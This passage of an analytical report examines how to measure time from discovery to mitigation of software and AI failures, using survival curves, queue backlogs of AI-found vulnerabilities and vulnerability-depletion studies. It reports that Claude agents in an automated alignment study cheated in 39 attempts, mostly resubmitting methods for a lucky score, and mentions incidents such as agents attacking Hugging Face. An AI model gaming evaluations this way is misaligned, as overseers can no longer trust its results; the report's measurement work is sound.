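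## Time from discovery to mitigation

If a failure's record gives the date it reached each grade, anyone can work out how long it took to get from one grade to another. This measure seems fairer than the others to developers that find many failures, because they can still score well by dealing with them quickly. But a failure has several possible start and end dates, and choosing different ones can change the result by months.

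### The dates in a flaw's life

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* divides the life of a software vulnerability into its introduction (when the supplier first releases the faulty software), discovery, exploitation, public disclosure and the release of a fix. The order varies. If a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw, the supplier often announces it and releases the fix on the same day, but an attacker who finds it first may begin exploiting it long before anyone else knows. The dates when the finder reports the flaw to the supplier and when users install the fix also matter for measuring the response.

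Here is an invented flaw with all of these dates except exploitation:

| Event | Date | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 March 2025 | −315 |
| Discovery | 10 January 2026 | 0 |
| Report to the supplier | 20 January 2026 | 10 |
| Fix released | 15 April 2026 | 95 |
| Disclosure | 20 April 2026 | 100 |
| Fix installed by a typical user | 1 June 2026 | 142 |

The time to mitigation could be 85 days (report to fix), 95 days (discovery to fix) or 142 days (discovery to installation). A supplier will probably prefer the 85-day figure, since it can't control how quickly finders report failures or customers install fixes. The typical user was exposed for 457 days.

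Like a count of entries, the interval from introduction to discovery gets worse when researchers do well. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with several authors from NIST, compares a decade of public vulnerability records. Where the faulty code could be dated, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Finding these old bugs raises the average age of flaws at discovery, even though the software is no worse than before.

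Few public sources hold enough dates to measure response times. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to suppliers, is one of the better ones because it publishes the dates of each report and release. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software.

| Source | Dates it offers | Interval a reader can work out |
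|---|---|---|
| CVE | Publication of the record; the fixed version, whose release date a reader can look up | Disclosure to fix |
| US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | Listing, after reliable evidence of an attack | Disclosure to known attack, in combination with CVE |
| AVID's public list | Report | None without another source |
| AI Incident Database | The event; sometimes a response | Event to response |
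| Techniques in ATLAS | The release that added the technique | None for a particular product |
| OWASP Top 10 | The edition | None |
| Zero Day Initiative | Report to the supplier; release | Report to fix |
| Anthropic's ledger | Discovery; patch | Discovery to patch |

The CVE interval is of limited use because it leaves out the time before the record is published. If a supplier publishes the record and the fix together, the interval is zero days, even if the supplier had known about the flaw for a year.

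### Flaws that are still open

Even with good dates, an average can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a developer knows of nine flaws and closes eight of them in 10 days each. Its mean time to mitigation is 10 days. The ninth flaw is much harder, and the developer finally closes it after 400 days. The mean is now:

(8 × 10 + 400) ÷ 9 ≈ 53 days

When the developer fixed the ninth flaw, its hardest, its mean time to mitigation rose from 10 days to 50. Because the mean counts only mitigated flaws, it would have stayed at 10 days if the developer had never fixed that one.

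The median avoids the jump, since the middle value of the nine is still 10 days. But a median of closed flaws also ignores flaws that are still open, so a developer that had closed eight flaws out of 80 could report the same median of 10 days.

The remedy comes from medical research, where many patients are still alive when a study ends. Researchers don't know how long those patients will live, only that each has survived at least a certain number of months. Statisticians call such cases censored. An open flaw is also censored. If it was discovered 60 days ago, its time to mitigation is more than 60 days.

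A survival curve uses this information to show the share of flaws still open at each age. Analysts usually estimate it with the Kaplan-Meier method. At each age when somebody closes a flaw, the analyst calculates what fraction of the flaws open and under observation just before that age stayed open, then multiplies the running estimate by that fraction.

Suppose a developer knows of ten flaws. It closed five of them 5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 days after discovery. The other five are still open after 8, 15, 30, 60 and 100 days.

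| Age in days | Flaws under observation | Closed at this age | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 69% × 4/5 = 55% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 55% × 2/3 = 37% |

Only seven flaws remain under observation at 10 days because the developer has closed two, and another is only 8 days old and may still be closed before day 10.

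On a graph, the line starts at 100 per cent and steps down to 80 per cent on day 5, 69 on day 10, 55 on day 20 and 37 on day 40, then stays there until day 100. It crosses 50 per cent on day 40, so the estimated median is 40 days. The median of the five closed flaws alone is 10 days.

For the developer with nine flaws, the curve falls to 11 per cent on day 10 and stays there until day 400, when the developer closes the last flaw and the curve reaches zero. With this measure, fixing the hardest flaw improves the result. Finding a new flaw doesn't in itself worsen the result, because the flaw starts with an age of zero and affects the curve only as it gets older.

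The method assumes that flaws which drop out of observation were as likely to be fixed later as other flaws of the same age. That is reasonable for a flaw reported last week, but the assumption fails if a developer removes a flaw from the list because it is too hard to fix. The method also can't include flaws that nobody knows about. Rescorla describes an earlier study by Chou and colleagues that used Kaplan-Meier estimates and found an average lifetime of 1.8 years for bugs in operating-system code. He couldn't compare this directly with his own results because his data didn't include flaws that outlasted his study period.

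Ordinary software now has a survival curve based on more than a billion repair records, which the security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's annual study of data breaches over four years of reports. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the results for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The curve counts instances, each roughly one flaw on one machine, and measures time from the date the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists the flaw as exploited. In the 2025 data, 35 per cent of instances were still open after 28 days, up from 27 per cent in 2024. The curve has a tail at 9 per cent, or about 47 million instances that organisations have no near-term prospect of closing.

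Abbasi also reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days, so the median alone does not show the change.

### Faster repairs and a longer queue

A developer can get faster and still fall further behind. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, explains how:

backlog = arrival rate × average time open

If a developer learns of five flaws each week and each stays open for four weeks, the backlog is 20. If discovery improves to 50 flaws a week and each stays open for only one week, the backlog is 50. The developer is handling each flaw four times as fast, but its list of open flaws is two and a half times as long. Anyone judging by the backlog alone would see a decline despite the large improvement in time to mitigation. The longer backlog still matters, because an attacker has more known flaws to choose from on any given day.

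In the Qualys data, the share of instances still open at day 28 fell from 45 to 35 per cent over four years, but the number still open rose from 31 million to 184 million because total instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Abbasi concludes that people can't keep up and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells products in this field, so this recommendation deserves more scepticism than the figures.

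Little's law holds for a queue in which flaws leave about as fast as they arrive, at least over the long run. AI-assisted discovery has produced queues that are nothing like that. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post, quoted the company's figures for May, which can be compared with its figures for November:

| Flaws that Claude found in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
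|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number unpatched tripled. Over these 23 weeks, Anthropic's total number of reports grew by about 149 a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. Dividing the November backlog by the arrival rate would suggest an average wait of 30 weeks, but at their current rate maintainers would need 196 weeks to clear it, even with no new reports. Neither figure measures time to mitigation, and the gap between them shows how far the queue is from a steady state.

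The totals for the two dates are not strictly comparable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November, so it sent more reports between the two dates than the increase suggests. Some of the unpatched reports may also be false alarms, because Anthropic sends many findings to maintainers without an outside check.

Those unchecked reports are fixed much less often. Lbath and colleagues give the November results as 464 fixed out of 1,871 reports that an outside security firm had reviewed (25 per cent), and 165 out of 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly (5 per cent). Maintainers do not seem to have had less time to fix the direct reports, since the reviewed ones are if anything more recent. In the May totals published by The Decoder, Anthropic counted 1,129 direct reports, about a third of the November total, and 467 reviewed reports,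 a quarter of the November total. Review itself probably helps, since a maintainer can act sooner on a flaw that somebody has already reproduced, though the reviewers also put the most severe findings first.

Other programmes differ as widely, as Lbath and colleagues show:

| Programme | Reports fixed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, which sends selected AI findings | 82 of 87 (94%) | To October 2026 |
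| OSS-Fuzz, a testing service built into projects' own workflow | 16,952 of 23,907 (71%) | Within 90 days |
| syzbot, which reports Linux bugs automatically | 2,168 of 8,387 (26%) | Within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | 506 of 2,118 (24%) | To November 2026 |

The figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot can be compared with each other because each is the share of reports fixed within 90 days, which is one point on a survival curve. The other two figures mix reports of different ages. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are older than AI-assisted discovery, so maintainers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed well before language models added more.

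Patch the Planet is a partnership with OpenAI that pairs security engineers with maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers have merged 69 per cent of its patches and fixed 24 per cent of the flaws it reported. Maintainers seem to handle a report more easily when it includes a patch, although the engineers may have written patches for the flaws that were easier to fix.

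In its update on the project, Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws. The Decoder reports that several maintainers asked the company to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says a backlog of AI-generated reports led to the closure of two programmes that paid for bug reports, including the one for the data-transfer tool curl. Slowing down or closing a programme shortens a maintainer's queue but leaves unreported flaws in the software.

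### Current figures for software

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet the time to fix a flaw barely changed in the sources they examined. The table gives their figures and those from the Verizon study, which CyberScoop reported.

| Interval | What the figure covers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Report to release of a fix | Zero Day Initiative, fixed cases, each year from 2016 to 2026 | 96 to 119 days |
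| Report to fix | Outside reports about Google's Chrome browser, 2026 | 36 to 45 days |
| Report to fix | Chrome reports that name an AI system as finder | 16 to 26 days |
| Detection to closure | Instances of exploited flaws, in Qualys's data | 9 days |
| Detection to full patching | Exploited flaws at organisations in Verizon's study | 43 days, up from 32 |
| CVE record to listing as exploited | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, each year since 2022 | 2 to 5 days |

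The 9-day and 43-day figures can both be correct. A company might patch most of its machines in a week and take another month to reach the last few, so a typical instance of a flaw is fixed quickly while the flaw itself takes much longer to disappear. Verizon also found that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent.

The steady figures from the Zero Day Initiative offer limited reassurance because they cover only fixed cases. The programme gives suppliers 120 days to fix a flaw. If suppliers fixed the same kinds of flaw as quickly as before and left all the extra ones open, the median time to a fix would not change. The most recent quarter has the highest median in the series, at 148 days, but it covers just six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that the public records are not enough to tell whether defenders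 have absorbed the extra work or attackers have not yet made full use of AI.

Even if the average repair time were constant, the number of unfixed flaws would grow as more were reported each day. If repairs took 100 days on average, 130 new flaws a day (the 2025 rate of CVE records) would leave about 13,000 unfixed at any time. At the 2026 rate of 295 a day, about 29,500 would be unfixed.

Chrome may handle AI-found flaws faster because those reports come with better evidence or concern more urgent flaws, so the faster handling doesn't show that AI sped up the repairs.

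### Dated cases from AI products

Three cases from earlier in this report have usable dates, but they measure different things:

| Case | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q's destructive prompt, July 2025 | Faulty update to patch | 2 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Start of the attack to OpenAI tracing it to its agents | 9 days |
| Claude's false police tip, 18 July 2026 | Event to a change in training | Unfinished in October, so more than 70 days |

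Averaging them would make no sense, and an average of completed repairs would leave out the police tip, which is a censored case.

A larger sample is possible for the software around models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects flaws in programs that use LLMs and identifies the affected and fixed versions of each. Anyone with the dates of the reports and fixed versions could calculate repair times for the whole collection. Where an exploit depends on what a model writes, the researchers replay predetermined attack text so that the result doesn't vary between runs. The repair times would therefore apply to the programs, not to the models inside them.

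When the failure is a model's own behaviour, the mitigation date is often a matter of choice, because the behaviour can decline over several releases without any one of them obviously being the fixed version. Anthropic assessed its models' alignment after several cybersecurity incidents and could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning involved. But it found that this reasoning had become less common from one production model to the next, and it suspects that changes in training were responsible.

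Suppose testers discover a failure in January, when it occurs in 20 per cent of trials. The rate falls to 12 per cent in a March release, 6 per cent in June and 3 per cent in September. The developer took two months to mitigate the failure if "mitigated" means a rate below 15 per cent, five months if it means below 10 per cent, and eight months if it means below 5 per cent. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing these rates can therefore choose which time to report.

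Fixes to AI services can reach users faster than fixes to ordinary software. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for programs on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines. When OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser, it released the new version to all users, so the wait between release and installation could be very short. This advantage doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded and run themselves.

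### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

If AI systems could also develop mitigations, the backlog of unmitigated failures might shrink. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten failures, including deception, prompt injection, privacy violation and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

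For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the research literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to make a small open model less prone to the failure. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train the model on the benchmarks' data.

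The score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model behaves well in 40 per cent of a benchmark's cases and training raises that to 85 per cent, the method has closed 45 points of the 60-point gap to 100 per cent, or 75 per cent of it. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the shares of the gaps closed using a geometric mean (multiplying them and taking the root). Shares of 90, 60 and 30 per cent give a combined score of about 55 per cent. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by training only for the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

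The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the failures, these methods reduced them in almost every case.

The researchers set no level at which a failure counted as mitigated. In the graded scheme, all ten failures would count as mitigated, whether the method closed 26 per cent of the gap or 96 per cent.

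For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The people could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities, which made the human result easy to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. Five agents working for 6.4 hours also use 32 agent-hours in total. At the researchers' estimate of $4 per agent-hour, that is still only about $128 before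 the cost of training, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Anthropic's comparison of agents and people on deception depends heavily on whether it uses averages or best results. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six people averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal; the other human proposals lowered the average.

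The 6.4 hours is the time from when the agents began searching for a method to when a method outscored a human idea in the laboratory. Other researchers had discovered the failures and built benchmarks for them long before the search began, and the agents did not repair any product that people were using. The study therefore measures at most one stage of the time from discovery to mitigation. It would measure that stage better if the researchers set a target beforehand, such as closing half of the gap, and reported how long the agents took to reach it for each failure.

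The benefit of a faster search depends on how long the other stages take. Suppose a developer who discovers a new failure spends 60 days building a reliable test for it, two days searching for a training method, and 30 days checking and releasing the new model. Even an instant search would cut the total only from 92 days to 90. Chen and colleagues recognise that their agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and suggest research on generating tests automatically from a few examples. For newly discovered failures, automatic test generation might save more time than better repairs.

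In a further experiment, closer to real product development, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 per cent on the simulated conversations, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, so it's unclear how much of it would reach users.

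### How developers could game the measure

A developer under pressure to report short repair times can count from a date after it learned of the flaw. If a researcher reports a flaw by email on 1 March, and the developer logs it on 20 March and releases a fix on 30 March, the recorded repair time is 10 days instead of 29. Recorded times can also change without any intent to mislead, when the start date is redefined. Anthropic's finding cards used to give the date a finding was "reported to tracker". They now give the date it was "discovered or logged", which can be earlier, so the same flaw can have a longer recorded repair time after the change.

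Measuring from the date of the report leaves out flaws that haven't been reported yet. By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 findings through those firms. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anthropic partly guards against late logging by publishing a coded fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, often before the maintainer hears about it, so that outsiders can later check that the details match. However, the date beside the fingerprint comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint appeared.

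The developer can also shorten the measured time by recording a flaw as fixed too early, for example when a programmer submits a patch that no one has checked. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7 per cent failed to remove the vulnerability completely. With AI models, a developer can repeat a test until it passes. If a failure counts as mitigated when it occurs no more than twice in 100 trials, a failure with a true rate of 5 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of passing a single test. If the developer runs ten tests and reports the best, the chance rises to about 72 per cent. Claude's agents tried something similar in the automated study. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

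Choosing easy flaws is harder to detect because every repair is real. With 100 days of programmers' time, a developer might fix 50 flaws that take two days each or two that take 50 days each. Fixing the easy ones gives it a much shorter average time to mitigation, even if either of the hard ones could do more damage than all 50 together. A survival curve shows the neglected flaws as a tail, but a developer can shrink the tail by logging more trivial flaws. If it has ten serious flaws open and adds 90 faults as minor as spelling mistakes, each fixed within a day, its curve drops to 10 per cent almost at once.

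Separate curves for each level of severity would prevent this, as long as the developer doesn't set the levels alone. Anthropic's dashboard can show three severity ratings for each flaw, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, so readers can see when they disagree. A developer could do the same for failures in its own models. It could also let the person who reported each failure record the start date and, after a retest, decide the end date.

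## Whether finding failures reduces the number left

A developer could fix every flaw within a day of finding it and still leave users almost as exposed as before, if the system has so many others that attackers never run out. Fixing five flaws does much more good when 30 others are undiscovered than when 400 are. Depletion is the fall in the number of undiscovered failures as people find and fix them. Security researchers have argued since 2004 about whether depletion happens fast enough to matter. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, which has much longer records than AI.

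### An argument for keeping quiet

Rescorla started the debate by asking what happens when a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a flaw in a widely used program. If she tells the supplier, it announces the flaw and releases a fix. Attackers read the announcement too, and many users are slow to install fixes, so attackers reach some of the users before they are protected. The damage from these attacks is Cpub, the cost of public exploitation.

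If she keeps quiet, there may be no cost at all, because attackers may never find the flaw. But an attacker who does find it can exploit it in secret for a while, at a cost of Cpriv. Eventually somebody notices, the supplier announces the flaw, and users bear Cpub as well. If p is the chance that attackers would find the flaw anyway, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if:

p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

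Suppose public exploitation would cost $1 million and private exploitation $250,000. Disclosure then costs $1 million for certain, while silence has an expected cost of $1.25 million × p, so disclosure is better only if p is above 0.8. That threshold would fall to 0.5 if the two costs were equal, and to 0.1 if private exploitation cost nine times as much as public. Rescorla expected private exploitation to cost less, because few attackers know about a secret flaw and, by one estimate he cites, such secrets leak in about a month.

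The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. Rescorla assumes that people find flaws in random order, so p, the chance that somebody else will find a particular flaw, is at most the share of all flaws that people find during the program's life. If they find 100 flaws, p is at most 0.25 when there are 400 in total and at most 0.01 when there are 10,000. So when there are too many flaws to deplete, an attacker is also unlikely to find the same flaw as the researcher, and her disclosure creates attacks without preventing many.

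### What a falling discovery rate would show

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but the rate of discovery may give a clue to their number. The Goel-Okumoto model, which engineers developed to predict software failures, assumes that each undiscovered flaw is equally likely to turn up in any given period. The expected rate of discovery is:

rate = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the number of flaws at release, b is the rate at which people find each remaining flaw, and t is the time since release. The number of flaws left is N × e^(−bt), so the discovery rate is always b times the number left. Here are two programs in which people find 40 flaws a year at first:

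| Years since release | 200 flaws, b = 0.2: flaws left | Found per year | 20,000 flaws, b = 0.002: flaws left | Found per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 20,000 | 40 |
| 2 | 134 | 27 | 19,920 | 40 |
| 5 | 74 | 15 | 19,801 | 40 |
| 10 | 27 | 5 | 19,604 | 39 |

A falling rate of discovery suggests that people are using up a limited stock of flaws, while a flat rate suggests that the stock is enormous or that developers keep adding to it. Both inferences assume that search effort stays the same. If half the people looking for flaws moved on to another program, the rate would halve even if the number of flaws left had not changed.

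Rescorla looked for a fall in the rate at which flaws were discovered, using data from ICAT, the forerunner of the US National Vulnerability Database. He examined four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He tried to fit a straight line and a Goel-Okumoto curve to the discoveries in each, but the Windows data were too irregular for the curve. He found no statistically significant decline in any of the four. He then grouped 1,391 flaws from a wider set of programs by when they were introduced, and looked at each year from 1997 to 2000 separately. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

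When he pooled all the flaws, the number found did fall with age, but the pooled data exaggerate depletion because they cover only discoveries from 1997 to 2002. A program released in 2000, for example, could not contribute a five-year-old flaw. Even so, he estimated that half of the flaws would remain after about 2.5 years, though he uses about 3.5 years elsewhere in the paper and his fitted exponential curve implies 2.8 years.

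The lack of a significant decline does not show that the rate was constant, particularly with only 39 or 51 flaws. The fitted lines for Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat all sloped downwards, but by too little to rule out chance. Rescorla acknowledges that his data were poor and that he had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws.

He also considers slow depletion, in which attackers eventually find every flaw. Then p is 1, which seems to favour disclosure, but the cost of silence may come years later, and economists give less weight to later costs. With his fitted curve, the present value of the expected cost is 89 per cent of the full amount at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and 66 per cent at 12 per cent. In the example, the $1.25 million cost of silence falls to about $1.11 million at the lower rate and $825,000 at the higher. Disclosure costs $1 million, so it is cheaper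 than silence only at the lower rate. If private exploitation added only 10 per cent to the cost, silence would be cheaper at both rates.

Most of Rescorla's simplifying assumptions favour disclosure. He assumes that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker, that people eventually find every flaw, and that patches never introduce new ones. His assumption that flaws are found in random order works against disclosure, because people who look in the same places are more likely to find the same flaws. He limits his conclusion to the routine publication of flaws of known types. He writes that research into new types may well be worthwhile, as may finding flaws that a supplier can fix without revealing them.

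### How often people find the same flaw

People independently find the same software flaw more often than they would if the number of flaws were nearly infinite. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment examined 182 flaws that Microsoft's security bulletins credited to outside finders from 2002 to 2004. Two or three finders had independently found the same flaw in 14 cases (7.7 per cent), and he confirmed this from their own reports or by email. Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, so these people found the same flaws within a fairly short time.

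If the chance were 7.7 per cent in every three months, it would reach the 0.8 of the example in about five years:

1 − 0.923²⁰ ≈ 0.80

That extrapolation is generous, because the flaws that two people find quickly are probably the easy ones. A study by RAND, a research institute, estimated a much lower rate, with two people finding the same flaw about 5.7 per cent of the time per year, according to a press release that the security company Flashpoint quotes. At that rate, the chance of two people finding the same flaw would take 27 years to reach 0.8. RAND also found that flaws in its dataset stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. Over that period, the chance would be about a third.

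Governments face the same choice as the researcher when they find a flaw they could use themselves. *Taking Stock*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that their decision to disclose depends partly on how likely someone else is to find and misuse the flaw. The rediscovery rates don't settle how likely that is, since most of the people in the Microsoft bulletins were not attackers. They do show that p can be far from zero, which is evidence against the case of no depletion.

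### OpenBSD over seven and a half years

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, looked for depletion in better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security and keep a public record of every code change. For each flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they traced the faulty code back to the version that introduced it. ICAT's lists of affected versions were less reliable because people who report a flaw often test only recent versions.

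Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62 per cent) were already in version 2.3, where the study began. That was about what one would expect, since at least 61 per cent of the lines in the final version had not changed since then. Ozment and Schechter looked for depletion only among these 87, so flaws that developers added later couldn't hide it.

The number of original flaws reported fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A separate trend test also showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Of seven reliability models, only one fitted the data and predicted the next discovery acceptably. According to this model, the expected rate fell from one flaw every 20 days to one every 42 days, and people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws. That would mean there were about 129 original flaws, with 42 still undiscovered.

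Depletion was slow even in this favourable case. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws found during the study. Ozment and Schechter point out in *Milk or Wine?*, a shorter account of the work, that the decline could also have another cause, because nobody recorded how many people were looking, how skilled they were or how long they spent. But counting flaws understates the improvement in OpenBSD, because its developers also added protections that made the remaining flaws less harmful.

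The estimate of 42 remaining flaws deserves less confidence than the decline. In his earlier paper, Ozment fitted models to 39 flaws in OpenBSD 2.2 from the 30 months to May 2000. The two models that fitted acceptably gave estimates of about 4 and 11 remaining flaws. Version 2.3 came out less than six months after version 2.2 and shared most of its code, yet people reported 60 more of version 2.3's original flaws after the middle of 2000. The larger study drew on more databases, which may explain part of the difference. The timing of the estimate also mattered, because reports of the original flaws fell from 11 in one six-month release period to 6 and then 5, which looked like depletion, and then rose to 12 in each of the next two.

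### Why discovery can speed up before it slows

The rate of discovery can rise while developers are fixing flaws, because the people looking for them get better at it. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs and a database of more than 30,000 exploitable flaws. They compared the time from release to the first publicly reported flaw with the time from the first to the second. The first interval was longer in 431 releases, or 62 per cent, though it would usually be shorter if people found the easiest flaws first. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases.

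Clark and colleagues call this quiet period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to unfamiliarity. Attackers need time to learn a new release, and after finding one flaw they may have the tools and knowledge to find another. Of the flaws they find first, 77 per cent also affected earlier versions, where people had missed them, so these flaws are not necessarily new or easy to find. Windows XP had 28 reported flaws in its first year and 119 in a single year about six years later, even though Microsoft had been repairing it throughout.

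The honeymoon effect is smaller than the researchers suggest when they say new software "overwhelmingly enjoys" one. If flaws turned up at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would still be longer than the wait between the first and second in about half of all releases, so 62 per cent is a moderate excess. Some releases also contain flaws already known from earlier versions, and when the researchers took these into account, the median ratio of the two waits fell to 1.0. A quiet first few months is therefore poor evidence that a new release has few flaws, but suppliers cannot count on a honeymoon.

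Discoveries also come in groups. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, objects that discovery models treat each find as independent. But when somebody describes a new type of mistake, others search for more examples, and a programmer who makes a mistake once may repeat it throughout a program. Ozment cites tests by Gopalakrishna and Spafford on five programs, which found that discoveries were dependent for some types of flaw and independent for others. His own OpenBSD data also contained some dependent discoveries. He concludes that the existing models are unsuitable for such data.

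Suppose people make 20 separate discoveries in one year, and one of them leads to 40 more copies of the same mistake. The next year they again make 20 discoveries, but none leads to copies. The total falls from 60 to 20, which looks as if the flaws are quickly running out, although the number of discoveries has not changed. Ozment suggests counting each discovery once, however many copies it reveals. He and Schechter had grouped closely related flaws in this way, so the decline they found is probably not just the end of one large batch.

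The same dependence weakens Rescorla's argument for not disclosing flaws. If one flaw leads researchers and attackers to the same next flaw, an attacker is more likely to find a flaw that researchers have found than if flaws were discovered in random order. Finding one flaw can also help a developer remove many others of the same type, as long as the developer searches for them before attackers do.

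### OpenBSD again, and Firefox to 2020

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Mozilla's Firefox browser. They collected 263 OpenBSD flaws from 22 years and 1,630 Firefox flaws from nine, then divided the number of flaws in each release by its lines of code. This density fell almost continuously in OpenBSD and showed a similar pattern in Firefox, so they concluded that both had become more secure with time.

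But the measured density of flaws in a release includes only those found by 2020. People had had 22 years to find flaws in the earliest OpenBSD release and only months for the latest. Suppose that every release of a program has 100 flaws, because developers add 20 a year and fix the 20 that people find. At that rate, people will have found 86 of the flaws in a ten-year-old release, 63 in a five-year-old release and 18 in a one-year-old release. The measured density would fall steeply from older releases to newer ones, although the program had not improved.

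Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last few releases. It probably matters less for the oldest ones, since half of the known Firefox flaws lasted under 308 days and 90 per cent lasted under 4.2 years. But those figures also leave out flaws nobody had found. The study's results are consistent with depletion but aren't strong evidence for it.

The density of flaws in newly written code rose and fell from release to release without clearly improving, so developers were still adding flaws. This finding does not depend on a long downward trend. The most common Firefox flaw was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allocated to it. Firefox and OpenBSD are mostly written in languages that allow this mistake. Using a language that prevents it would improve future releases more than finding the existing overflows one at a time.

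### The Firefox clear-out of 2026

Mozilla thinks AI has improved the chances of finding the remaining flaws. In 2026 it reported using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Its developers made about 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla takes the optimistic view that defects are "finite", which implies that defenders could in principle find them all.

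Only three CVE numbers credited Claude, so someone who followed only the CVE records would have missed most of this work. The 1,630 Firefox flaws that Shi and colleagues collected had 809 CVE numbers between them, about one for every two flaws. A study of whether finding flaws in Firefox reduces the number left therefore needs Mozilla's own bug records.

Any program has a finite number of flaws. Whether finding them noticeably reduces the number left depends on how many there are compared with how many people can find, and on how quickly developers add more. In April, Mozilla fixed about 14 times as many flaws as its previous monthly average of 30. In the Goel-Okumoto model, a better search method raises b, so a jump like this would occur whether Firefox had 3,000 undiscovered flaws or 30,000. The number of fixes in later months would be better evidence of how many flaws remain. The table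 shows what would happen if Mozilla kept searching equally hard with an equally good model, fixed everything it found and added no new flaws.

| Month | Fixes if 3,000 flaws were undiscovered before April | Fixes if 30,000 were undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 423 | 423 |
| May 2026 | 363 | 417 |
| October 2026 | 170 | 388 |
| April 2027 | 68 | 357 |

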